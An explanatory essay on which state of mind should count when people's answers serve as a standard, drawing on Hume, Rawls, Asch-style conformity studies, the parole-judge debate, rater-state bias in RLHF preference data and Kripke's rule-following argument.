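# Ideal and actual respondents: whose state of mind should count when people are asked what they think or want

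## What it means to take a person's answer as the standard

Many practices, and several theories in ethics, treat what people say or choose as a standard. Doctors ask patients for consent before they operate, councils poll residents before they build, and economists infer what a household values from what it buys. Some philosophers hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want, or that an act is right when a suitably placed observer would approve of it. A person answers the same question differently depending on whether they are tired, frightened, well informed or sitting next to a relative, so anyone who treats the answer as a standard has to say which state of mind counts.

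In this report, a *respondent* is a person in the state they are in when they answer, so two conversations with the same woman can involve two respondents. Her *actual answer* is whatever she says or chooses in the state she is in. The *intended respondent* is the same woman in the state in which the questioner means to treat her answer as the standard. The *conditions* are the description of state and setting that identifies the intended respondent, usually something like "calm, sober and aware of the facts".

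### One question, four answers

Ana is 70 and owns her house. On four occasions someone asks her whether she wants to sell it and move near her son.

| State | Ana's situation when she answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Her son is in the room | Yes |
| s₂ | She is exhausted after a hospital stay | No |
| s₃ | She has seen the costs | Yes |
| s₄ | She has thought about it for a year | Unsure |

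A(q, p, s) is the answer that person p gives to question q in state s, where s covers both the person's condition and the setting. If q is the question about the house, then A(q, Ana, s₁) = yes, A(q, Ana, s₂) = no, and so on down the table. The phrase "what Ana wants" specifies a question and a person but no state. This wouldn't matter if Ana gave the same answer in every state, as she presumably would if asked whether she wants her roof to leak. But her answer about the house varies with the state, so the phrase has no definite value until we specify s.

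Naming some conditions may not be enough to fix an answer. "Calm, rested and alone" can describe Ana both before and after she has seen the costs. In general, conditions C select a set of states, and C fixes an answer to q only if A(q, p, s) is the same for every s in that set. A very demanding description may fit no state that Ana will ever be in, and then her answer can only be estimated, not elicited. Taking her most frequent answer doesn't solve the problem either, because the result depends on when she is asked. She has said "yes" twice, "no" once and "unsure" once, but three more visits during the week after the hospital stay would probably have given "no" the majority.

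Ana may have had a single settled want all along, which the four answers express with varying accuracy. Anyone who thinks so still has to say which answer to believe. The settled want is usually described as what she would say with the pressure off and the facts in front of her, and that description again refers to a state of mind she would have to be in.

Deciding what belongs in s is also complicated, because real cases tend to mix effects on a person's judgment with changes in their circumstances. The hospital stay may have tired Ana, which could be a reason to discount her answer. It may also have changed her life, and perhaps she now needs a clinic close to the house and far from her son. In that case her "no" is a sensible answer about new circumstances, and the question has changed along with the state.

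### Fact, preference and moral value

Which state of mind matters depends partly on the kind of question asked. Whether moving would lower Ana's yearly expenses is a question of fact. Whether she would rather live near her son or stay among her neighbours is a question of personal preference. Whether her son is wrong to press her, or whether she owes it to a dependent neighbour to stay, is a question of moral value. A single "yes" can be taken as an answer to more than one of these questions. When Ana agrees after seeing the costs, she may mean that she would like to move, or she may only be conceding that moving is cheaper.

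In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume described a view that separates fact from preference. On this view, if people hold a thousand different opinions about one matter of fact, exactly one is true, but a thousand different sentiments about one object are all right, because a sentiment refers to nothing beyond itself. Hume did not accept the view as it stood. He observed that nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton, so some responses of taste must be better than others even though beauty exists only in the mind. Philosophers still disagree about whether moral questions resemble questions of fact, questions of taste or neither.

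### Evidential and constitutive roles

Suppose a witness reads a station clock and reports that it showed twenty past three. Her answer has an *evidential role*, meaning that it is evidence of a fact that does not depend on her answer. A questioner asks about her eyesight, the light and her distance from the clock because these affect how reliable her answer is, and would set her report aside if a photograph of the clock turned up.

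Suppose a man says that he likes a certain record. He might lie or misspeak, but if he listens to it with pleasure every evening, no photograph could show that he doesn't like it. His answer has a *constitutive role*, meaning that an answer given under the right conditions makes the thing true or valuable.

Theorists of morality and of well-being both distinguish attitudes that make something right or good from attitudes that only track what is right or good. On the theories Kawall defends in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), an ideal observer's approval makes an act right, rather than just detecting that it was already right. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes subjectivists about well-being as people who think that the relevant desire "grounds, not merely tracks" the truth about what is good for someone.

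Ana's answer can play either role. Her son might treat her "yes" as a forecast that she will be happier near him. The experience of other people who moved at 70 is then evidence too, and might outweigh what she says. Or he might think that moving is best for her because she wants it, in which case other people's experience matters only to the extent that it would affect what she wants. If her answer is evidence, there is an obvious reason to ask her under good conditions, since they make the answer more accurate. In the constitutive role, there is nothing for the answer to be accurate about, and it is less clear why what she wants in one state of mind should count for more than what she wants in another. The philosopher David Enoch later turned this point into an objection.

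The two roles can also occur together. For Kawall, the verdict of a hypothetical all-knowing observer is constitutive, and the judgements of actual, reasonably informed people are evidence of it. Critics object that ordinary people could never know how such an observer would react. Kawall replies that they need only predict the reaction, much as a zoologist can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. His reply is persuasive for his own example of torture, where the prediction is easy. He concedes that people will get some complex cases wrong, and a choice as finely balanced as Ana's may well be one of them.

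### From Hume's true judge to Firth's ideal observer

Descriptions of the right person to ask are much older than the present debate. Hume gave his "true judge" of art five marks: strong sense, delicate sentiment, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. The joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. Hume also thought a judge's passing state mattered. Judging well takes serenity and attention, and a man in a fever would not insist that his palate could decide about flavours. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which one taster detects leather in a barrel of wine, another detects iron, and the company laughs at both until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. The tasters' reports were evidence of the key, which was there whatever anyone tasted. Beauty, on Hume's account, does not exist independently of observers in that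 way. He compares it to colour, where people call the look of a thing in daylight to a healthy eye its true colour. He also allowed for differences that no standard can settle. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being at fault at any age. Some of the variation in Ana's answers could be of this blameless kind.

Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people examine their own conduct by dividing themselves into an agent and a spectator, who tries to see the agent as a fair and impartial stranger would. The spectator's view can differ from that of actual onlookers. A person who has acted well can approve of themselves because of what others would feel if they were better informed, even if no one ever praises them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry, Hume's impartial spectator served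 mainly to explain the moral judgements people make, whereas Smith's served to assess and justify them. Roderick Firth's article "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) explicitly analysed moral statements in terms of such an observer. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, reports that Firth required the observer to be omniscient, omnipercipient (roughly, able to picture everything vividly), disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise human. Firth considered adding love and compassion but decided against it, because he thought their value to a judge lies in the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them. Campbell adds benevolence. Kawall notes that it is controversial whether Hume and Smith held a theory of Firth's kind, but counts them as clear precursors.

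### Rawls's competent judges and considered judgements

A year before Firth's article appeared, the American philosopher John Rawls published *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), which gave a specification that actual people could meet. The paper grew partly out of his 1950 doctoral dissertation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*. Rawls wanted a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests, and thought the objectivity of ethics depended on whether such a method exists, whatever causes moral judgements. The method starts from the verdicts of certain people under certain circumstances, and he describes the people and the circumstances separately.

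For Rawls, a competent moral judge has four characteristics. The judge is of at least normal intelligence; Rawls requires no more than this because he assumes that ordinary people, as well as brilliant ones, have moral insight. The judge knows what a person of average intelligence knows about the world, and also knows the facts of the case. The judge is reasonable, which means using inductive logic to decide what to believe, looking for reasons on each side, staying open to further evidence, and allowing for their own biases. The judge also has sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, from experience where possible and otherwise from imagination, and gives each interest the care they would give it if it were their own.

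Even a competent judge has bad days, so Rawls adds seven conditions that a verdict must meet to count as a *considered judgement*:

1. The judge will suffer no foreseeable consequences, such as punishment, for deciding one way or the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain in any immediate and personal way.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests. Hypothetical cases are out, and Rawls prefers ordinary and fairly easy ones, since people have had a chance to reflect on those.
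4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair opportunity to state their side.
5. The judge feels certain of the verdict.
6. The verdict is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have, by and large, decided similar cases the same way.
7. The verdict is intuitive, in the sense that the judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles. Long inquiry beforehand is compatible with this.

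Rawls then looks for an "explication" of these judgements, a set of principles that would reproduce them case by case if someone applied the principles deliberately. The seventh condition is needed because verdicts that people had derived from a principle could not fairly test it. For the same reason, he refuses to define competent judges by the opinions they hold. He picks characteristics that experience shows a person must have before we can expect them to come to know something, and he contrasts this with ideologies that assign competence to a race or a class.

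The judgements therefore serve as evidence. Assuming people have some capacity to know right from wrong, these judgements are the most likely to be correct, but they can still be mistaken. Rawls gives the example of blaming people for traits they could not have avoided by choosing differently. When shown the principle that this is unfair, people often accept the principle and withdraw the blame. He explains why the source of the judgements matters by asking how much confidence anyone would have in principles drawn from the judgements of people who were mentally ill or under severe duress.

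The scheme has drawbacks, some of which Rawls admits. The tests for competence are vague in borderline cases. The stability condition also excludes the questions on which people most want help. For example, if a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest do not know, none of their verdicts counts. The requirement to treat every interest with the care one gives one's own looks more like a moral commitment to impartiality than a general aid to knowledge, although Rawls presents it as a habit that favours fair decisions.

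Ana's case also shows how closely the conditions fit the kind of question Rawls had in mind. They would suit a third party deciding whether her son is treating her fairly, but not Ana deciding where to live, since she cannot be immune from the consequences of her own move and it would be odd to want her to have no stake in it. More strangely, the certitude condition would discard her fourth answer, "unsure", which is the one she thought about most, and keep a confident "yes" from an afternoon with the figures.

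Several of Rawls's conditions are early versions of methods that later writers developed separately for getting from actual answers to the answer of an intended respondent. A questioner can exclude *interference* by setting aside any answer spoiled by coercion, manipulation, distraction, intoxication or something similar, as the son's presence may have spoiled Ana's first answer. A questioner can add information and ask what Ana would say if she knew more, up to every relevant fact. A questioner can also keep all the conflicting choices and infer the one preference that would best explain them, or define the right answer as the one Ana would reach if she completed a process of reflection, whether or not she ever does.

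## How much answers change with the respondent's state

All of these methods assume that answers vary enough with the respondent's state for the choice of state to matter. Ana is made up, but psychologists have looked for this variation in real people, mostly by asking the same question while changing one thing about the respondent's condition or who they are with.

### Appetite

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, a hospital and several shops. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, nuts and chocolate bars. Each person chose a snack to be delivered a week later, at a time of day they knew in advance. Some chose just after lunch, when most would be full, and others chose late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. Delivery was also at one of these two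 times, which made four groups of 50.

| State when choosing | State expected at delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% |
| Full | Full | 26% |

When people chose a snack to be delivered a week later, expecting to be hungry then raised the share of unhealthy choices by 30 to 34 percentage points, which is sensible planning. But being hungry while choosing also raised it, by 18 to 22 points, although that hunger would be long gone when the snack arrived. The economist George Loewenstein calls this an empathy gap within one person, because someone in one bodily state has trouble imagining what they will want in another.

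A week later, the researchers came back with the full range of snacks and let everyone choose again. Of the 99 people who had planned to eat fruit, about seven in ten now took something unhealthy. Only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. An empathy gap can't fully explain this, because many people switched even in the groups that were equally hungry or equally full both times.

Read and van Leeuwen explain the switch with a model in which people give extra weight to immediate benefits. Suppose the fruit is worth 25 on the day and 200 later (for health, say), the chocolate is worth 100 on the day and 100 later, and anything that isn't immediate counts for half. A person choosing on the spot values the fruit at 25 + 100 = 125 and the chocolate at 100 + 50 = 150, so they take the chocolate. A week earlier, all the benefits are in the future and count for half, so the fruit comes to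 112.5 and the chocolate to 100, and the person picks the fruit. Each snack's benefits are the same in both calculations, and the preference reverses only because the snack is closer.

Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day, which is an obvious weakness. People are also more tired at five o'clock than at one, and this may account for part of the difference. The stakes were also low. Even so, the result suggests that asking people in advance isn't enough to get a cool-headed answer, because the advance answers still depended on whether people had just eaten.

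### Social pressure

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines matched a reference line in length. Each group had one real subject and six to eight confederates, whom Asch had told to answer wrongly on certain trials before the subject's turn. His 123 subjects answered wrongly on 36.8% of those trials. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite a later analysis of 44 close replications in which the average error rate was 25%.

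Franzen and Mader also repeated the experiment at the University of Bern, with five confederates in each group and 202 valid subjects, mostly in their early twenties. The subjects made almost no mistakes when the confederates answered correctly. When the confederates answered wrongly, 33% of the subjects' answers were wrong, ranging from 10% on one trial to 47% on another. Subjects randomly chosen to earn one Swiss franc for each correct answer had an error rate of 25%. A franc isn't much, and Franzen and Mader leave open whether a larger sum would remove the effect.

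After judging the lines, the same groups answered five yes-or-no questions about who should have more power or freedom in Switzerland. Franzen and Mader randomised whether the confederates answered yes or no.

| Should they have more power or freedom? | Subjects saying yes when the group said yes | Subjects saying yes when the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
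| Employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

The average gap is 38 points, about as large as Asch's error rate. Franzen and Mader call it a conformity rate and note the similarity, but the two figures measure different things. Asch's error rate compares answers with the actual lengths of the lines, while the 38 points are the difference between two groups pressured in opposite directions. Nobody answered the political questions alone, so the study can't show how far each group moved. If half the subjects would have said yes to more union power in private, each group moved a little over 20 points, but the private figure could just as well be 35% or 65%. An older experiment by Richard Crutchfield, which Franzen and Mader describe, did include people who answered individually. Only 19% of them agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels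 threatened, compared with 58% of those under group pressure. The samples were small, with 40 people in one condition and 50 in the other.

It is also unclear whether the people who went along came to doubt their own view or kept it and said something else. As *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* notes, Asch's experiments only partly show how other people's opinions affect one's own. The difference matters when a questioner tries to correct for this influence. If Ana says "yes" to please her son but privately disagrees, the questioner can recover her view by asking again after he leaves. If his presence has changed what she wants, she may well give the same answer when she is alone.

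Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, studied something closer to an ordinary conversation. They asked 58 people about a local political issue before and after a group discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, and 38% changed their opinion. In a comparison condition, where people only received written information against their initial view, 8% did. But a discussion supplies arguments as well as pressure, so some people may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument.

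### Fatigue and the parole judges

The best-known evidence on fatigue comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days. The judges had more than 22 years of experience on average, heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. A late-morning snack and a lunch break divided the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and nearly none by the end, and the share returned to about 65% after the break. The pattern remained after controlling for the gravity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonment and whether a rehabilitation programme was available.

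Danziger and colleagues suggest that making repeated decisions tires judges, and that tired judges tend to leave things as they are, which for a prisoner means staying in prison. Refusing seems easier than granting. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and favourable rulings 7.4, and the written verdicts for favourable rulings were almost twice as long. But the researchers did not measure fatigue directly, and they could not tell whether the breaks helped through rest, food or a better mood.

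Their conclusion also assumes that the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. They argue that it was, because the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the judge decided when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, disputed this after obtaining data on 227 decisions from 12 hearing days and interviewing lawyers and a parole judge. According to Glöckner's (2016) summary in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, they objected that prisoners without a lawyer usually go last in a session and are less likely to get parole. In that case the success rate would fall during a session even if the judge stayed fresh. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persists when they control for legal representation, but Glöckner points out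 that they did not say whether it remains as steep.

Glöckner's own objection is statistical. Because favourable rulings take longer, a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to postpone the cases that are going to succeed. He simulated a judge who never tires or makes a mistake. The cases came in random order, 36% of them deserved a favourable ruling, and each session lasted 60 minutes. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases would still fit into the session, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Out of 100 waiting cases, about 4 favourable and 29 unfavourable ones would fit, so a case heard then has roughly a 13% chance of success. The postponed cases then open the next session and raise its initial success rate. In the simulation, the rate fell from about 45% to almost zero over a session.

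This explanation requires the judge to guess roughly how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger and colleagues say that judges had no such details. Glöckner therefore ran another version in which the judge has no foresight and stops after a case runs past the time limit. The decline disappeared, but a drop of roughly 15 points returned when he left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study did, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before. Long cases are more likely to run over the limit and end a session. They are also more often decided favourably, so leaving out the final cases removes a disproportionate number of favourable rulings.

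Glöckner admits that his account is incomplete, because the real success rate started at 65%, well above his 45%, and was high even first thing in the morning, when there were few postponed cases to explain it. He also gives a reason to doubt the size of the original effect. The drop that Danziger and colleagues observed was almost two standard deviations, whereas a replication of mental depletion across 23 laboratories, with 2,142 participants, found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Judges may well become somewhat harsher as they tire, but the fall from 65% to nearly zero can't be read as a measure of fatigue, because it mixes any such effect with the scheduling of cases and the handling of the data.

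### What happens when answers from different states are averaged

Unlike these studies, large collections of answers usually don't record the state people were in when they answered, so a state that is common among the respondents can shape the overall result without anyone noticing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, examine this possibility for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training AI language models. Paid raters compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these marks, called labels, to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much raters will like a response. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with higher predicted scores.

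Developers commonly assume that each pair of responses has one fixed probability of a rater preferring A to B, and treat disagreement as noise around it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give each state its own probability. If a rater in state s values response A at r(A | s) and response B at r(B | s), then

pₛ = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The function σ turns a difference in value into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and larger differences give probabilities closer to 0 or 1. The labels reflect the average of pₛ over the states raters worked in, weighted by how common each state was.

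Suppose rested raters value response A 1 unit more than response B, and strained raters value A 2 units less than B. A rested rater prefers A with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and a strained rater with probability σ(−2) = 0.12. If each group supplies half the labels, the average probability of preferring A is (0.73 + 0.12) / 2, or about 0.43, so the data show a preference for B. A reward model that fits this figure exactly will score A about 0.3 units below B, which matches neither group's values.

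If strained raters supply a fraction f of the labels, the average is about 0.73 − 0.61f, which drops below 0.5 once f passes roughly 38%. Rested raters can therefore supply a clear majority of the labels and still be outvoted, because strained raters favour B more consistently than rested raters favour A.

Collecting more labels doesn't help if the mix of states stays the same. With 100 independent labels, each as likely to come from a strained rater as from a rested one, A has about a 5% chance of winning a majority, and with 1,000 labels it has about a one in a million chance. Random errors tend to cancel out as the data grow, but a tendency that many raters share stays in the average, so the extra data only make the reversed result look more certain.

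Raters who work for the same firm on the same schedule may all be strained at the same time, so their answers may not be independent. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same cluster, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change the average shift.

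Their own examples involve smaller shifts. If 20% of labels come from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing A by 15 percentage points, the overall probability rises from 0.50 to 0.53. An ideally fitted reward model would then score A 0.12 units higher than B. Under ideal optimisation, training on that reward multiplies the odds of the language model producing A instead of B by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ at 0.1, an illustrative value, the odds would more than triple.

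The paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit but doesn't measure any effect of state, and all its numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strained raters prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation and delay advice. Their evidence that rating work is stressful comes mainly from content moderation, where people must view violent and abusive material, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about raters who compare responses. Their proposed pilot would give 200 prompts, half of them about trauma or loneliness, to three versions of one openly available model. Even a positive result would only show that the versions differ in emotional style. To attribute a difference to the raters' state, researchers would need records of individual raters over time, or an experiment comparing ratings made under stress with ratings made under neutral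 conditions.

*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) presents a system that takes mood and fatigue into account when choosing who labels an item. In tests, it made fewer labelling errors than a method that ignored mood and fatigue. But Mortágua simulated the annotators and assumed that fatigue lowers their accuracy, so the tests don't measure how much fatigue affects real people.

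### Which state to believe

Even a perfect measurement of these effects would not settle which state's answer to use. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask "whose preferences, in what state, define alignment?" In the rater example, the average is the same whether we treat strain or rest as the distortion, so calling it biased assumes that the rested rater is the intended respondent. That assumption is probably right for most prompts, but a distressed rater might notice that a reply to a grieving person is cold when a rested colleague would miss it.

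The snack experiment raises the same difficulty. Read and van Leeuwen hold that when a choice has delayed consequences, the preferences that matter are those a person will have when the consequences arrive. By that standard, most of the people who planned to eat fruit should have got chocolate. Yet they also class the chocolate as a "vice", something that gives more pleasure now and less benefit over time, and they compare the people who planned ahead to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Given the same percentages, someone who cares about health will side with the plan, and someone who thinks people should get what they want when they eat it will side with the later choice.

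In the parole case, the time of a judge's lunch shouldn't legally affect a prisoner's release. If fatigue did cause part of the decline, we would have a reason to object to the variation, but we still wouldn't know which rulings were correct. The judges might have been too harsh at the end of a session or too lenient at the start. Only the line experiment avoids this problem, because anyone can check a subject's answer by measuring the lines. Franzen and Mader could pay subjects for correct answers about length, but they offered no such payment for the political questions, which had no correct answers.

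## Questions that have a correct answer

When a questioner can check answers against the truth, as in Asch's experiments on comparing the lengths of lines, good conditions for answering are those in which the respondent is most often right.

### Choosing a state by measured accuracy

Suppose Vera identifies birds from sound recordings for a museum. The curator has 2,000 recordings from people who saw the bird while it sang, so he knows the species in each one. He randomly splits the recordings into two halves. Over several months, Vera works through one half when she is rested and the other late in the evening, when she is tired.

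| Vera's state | Right on common species (800 recordings) | Right on rare species (200 recordings) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 760 (95%) | 120 (60%) | 880 (88%) |
| Tired | 600 (75%) | 140 (70%) | 740 (74%) |

The museum also has 500 recordings that nobody has identified. If Vera does as well on those as she did on the test, she will get about 440 right when rested and 370 when tired, so the curator should ask her when she is rested. He doesn't need to know why rest helps. Her being rested matters only because she is more accurate then, so if she had scored higher when tired, the intended respondent would be tired Vera.

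This reasoning assumes that her accuracy carries over to the new recordings, and it may not. Suppose they come from a remote marsh where most of the birds are rare. When rested, Vera gets 95 per cent of recordings of common species right and 60 per cent of those of rare species. When tired, she gets 75 per cent and 70 per cent right. She therefore does better tired if more than two-thirds of the recordings contain rare species. Perhaps when she is rested she thinks about which birds live in the district, which helps her with common species but misleads her about rare ones. The curator can reduce the risk by testing her on recordings that resemble the new ones, but he can't check her accuracy on the new ones without already having the answers he wants from her.

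Vera's answers are evidence of what the bird was, since it was already a warbler or a wren before she heard it. The method depends on this, because the curator needs correct answers that he didn't get from Vera.

### Kripke's argument about addition

Arithmetic seems to supply correct answers more reliably than anything else. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke set out an argument that makes even these answers hard to account for. He presented it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*) rather than as his own conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains the argument in detail.

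Jones has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that until now she has used the word "plus" to mean a different function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If Jones wants to go on using the word as she always has, the sceptic says, she should answer 5.

Kripke calls this suggestion "absolutely wild". But it isn't logically impossible, so there should be some fact about Jones that shows it to be false. Her past answers don't show this, because they all fit both functions. She may have given herself a general instruction, such as to count out two piles and then count them together. But the sceptic can raise the same doubt about the instruction, since "count" might have meant something that differs from counting once a pile reaches 57. Kripke considers other candidates,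 including a mental image and a distinctive feeling that goes with adding, and argues that none of them rules out quus.

The sceptic allows Jones a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about her mind and behaviour. So if she can't find a fact that made her mean addition, the sceptic infers that no such fact exists. The same argument applies to the present, because whatever was missing yesterday is still missing today. If nobody ever means one function rather than another, nothing makes 125 the correct answer to Jones's question.

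The obvious reply is that Jones meant addition because she would have answered 125 if asked. This is *dispositionalism*, the view that what people mean by a word consists in how they are disposed to use it. In its simple form, the view has trouble accounting for mistakes. A pupil who never carries will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions fix what she means by "+", she means a function like addition but without carrying, and 28 is the correct answer.

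To avoid this, the dispositionalist has to say which of a person's answers count. The natural choice is the answers the person would give under ideal conditions, which amounts to naming an intended respondent. The curator chose the conditions by comparing Vera's answers with correct ones, but the dispositionalist can't do that, because the answers given under ideal conditions have to determine which answers are correct. Critics of dispositionalism say nobody can describe those conditions without first saying which answer is right.

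### Replies on behalf of dispositions

Some sums are too long for anyone to finish, so Jones has no disposition to answer them. A sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend beyond anything that will happen. A glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it will never get there. In the same way, Jones's answers to enormous sums would be the ones she got by repeating her usual procedures often enough.

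Paul Boghossian answered that the two cases differ. The glass would not have to change to break on Alpha Centauri, but Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to finish the sum. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet nobody concludes that she has the potential to be world champion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that using a procedure is itself a case of following a rule, which is what Blackburn was trying to explain. The accompanying *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* also conclude that adding brainpower to the ideal conditions won't solve the problem.

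In 2020 Jared Warren described the conditions more carefully. He proposed that Jones means addition if she is stably disposed to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. Normal situations are those in which nothing interferes with her thinking, so she isn't drunk, exhausted or badly hungover, and there are no mind-bending chemicals in the air. Her disposition is stable if, as she answers more questions, the ratio of answers that aren't the sum to answers that are tends towards zero. Warren considers it an advantage that these conditions can be stated without mentioning what she means.

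Taken literally, the stability requirement is too strict. Someone who gets one sum in every hundred wrong, however long she goes on, has a ratio that settles near 0.01 and never approaches zero. A dispositionalist could probably fix this by requiring only a low error rate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a deeper objection. Jones could have Warren's disposition and mean addition, or she could have the same disposition but mean some other function and get the answers wrong. There are infinitely many such functions, and it is hard to see how a description of normal situations could rule them all out without stating that Jones means addition.

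A dispositionalist can reject this. If meaning addition is the same thing as having the disposition, then nobody who has it could mean something else, and there is nothing to exclude. This reply has some force, but it doesn't help with the pupil. She may fail to carry even when she is sober, attentive and well rested, and Warren's conditions would then make 28 the right answer to her question. Most people would say that she has made a mistake. The dispositionalist could add the condition that the pupil would correct herself after a lesson. But a teacher of quus would lead her to change 125 to 5, so the dispositionalist must specify a good teacher, and a good teacher of addition teaches the right answers.

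The objection doesn't show that meaning is independent of what people are inclined to do. Crispin Wright's 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism* cites Wittgenstein's comparison between meaning and character. A person's character depends on how they are inclined to behave, but they can still act out of character. Meaning might likewise depend on a speaker's overall practice and still allow for individual errors. The comparison works well for an occasional slip but less well for the pupil, because she regularly fails to carry.

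David Lewis supplemented dispositions with naturalness. He argued that addition is a more natural function than quaddition, whose definition needs an extra "or", and that this makes addition the more eligible meaning. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both functions and the properties that figure in scientific laws. Lane argues in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox* that dispositionalists take the sameness of signs for granted, since a disposition to respond to "+" is a disposition to respond to many separate marks and sounds as the same sign. A sceptic who can ask what makes two sums cases of the same function can also ask what makes two marks cases of the same sign.

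Some philosophers, including Boghossian, respond to these difficulties by treating facts about what people mean or think as basic, not as something to be explained by behaviour. The curator can keep testing Vera despite this dispute, because he can take it as settled that "wren" means wren and find out when she recognises one. The difficulty arises for someone who holds that the respondent's answer helps determine what is correct, and then wants to choose the conditions for asking her by how often she is right.

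### The triviality of "whatever it takes"

One way out is to define the ideal conditions as whatever conditions make the respondent judge correctly. Wright pointed out that this makes any such definition trivial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out his reasoning with a formula, where C stands for the conditions, x for a thing and F for a quality:

If C holds, then x is F if and only if the respondent judges that x is F.

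The formula means only that judgement and fact agree under C. They might agree because the judgement makes x F, which would give it a constitutive role, or because the respondent is good at detecting F. If C is defined as "whatever it takes for the respondent to be right about whether x is F", the formula becomes "if the respondent is right about whether x is F, then x is F if and only if she judges that it is". This is true of every quality and every respondent. It is even true of a coin tossed to forecast the weather, with heads for rain, because whenever the forecast is right, the coin lands heads if and only if it will rain. This doesn't show that the coin causes the rain or that it is worth consulting.

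Wright therefore requires a substantial description of the conditions, one that doesn't guarantee a correct judgement by definition. The description also can't presuppose facts about which things are F, because the judgements are supposed to determine those facts. Anyone who understands the concept of F must be able to see that the formula is true without doing an experiment, and there must be no better explanation of its truth than that the judgements determine the facts. Judgements about pain fail this last test. An attentive person who judges that they are in pain is right, but only because pain is so hard to miss, and the judgement doesn't create the pain.

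The formula begins with the conditions because of a problem that Mark Johnston identified. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room, and turning on the light to judge its colour makes it turn green. If being red meant "would look red in good light", the chameleon in the dark wouldn't be red, but it is. Wright's formula avoids this problem by covering only cases in which the light is already on. Similarly, taking an anxious man somewhere quiet to ask whether he is anxious may calm him down.

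### Why colour is easier

Hume compared beauty to colour, and colour is the best example of a quality that meets Wright's requirements. To judge a surface's colour, an observer must have it in full view, fairly still and not too far away. The light should be like unshaded outdoor light at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must have normal eyesight, pay attention, understand the colour word and have no doubt that these conditions hold. A questioner can check all of this without knowing what colour the surface is.

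Johnston identified redness with a disposition to look red to standard perceivers under standard conditions. Philip Pettit more cautiously holds that our concept of red picks out whatever property produces sensations of red in normal observers under normal circumstances, and he leaves it to others to find out what that property is. He also notes that ordinary speakers don't need to know any such formula. They learn the word from examples and correction, and philosophers extract the formula from how speakers use it.

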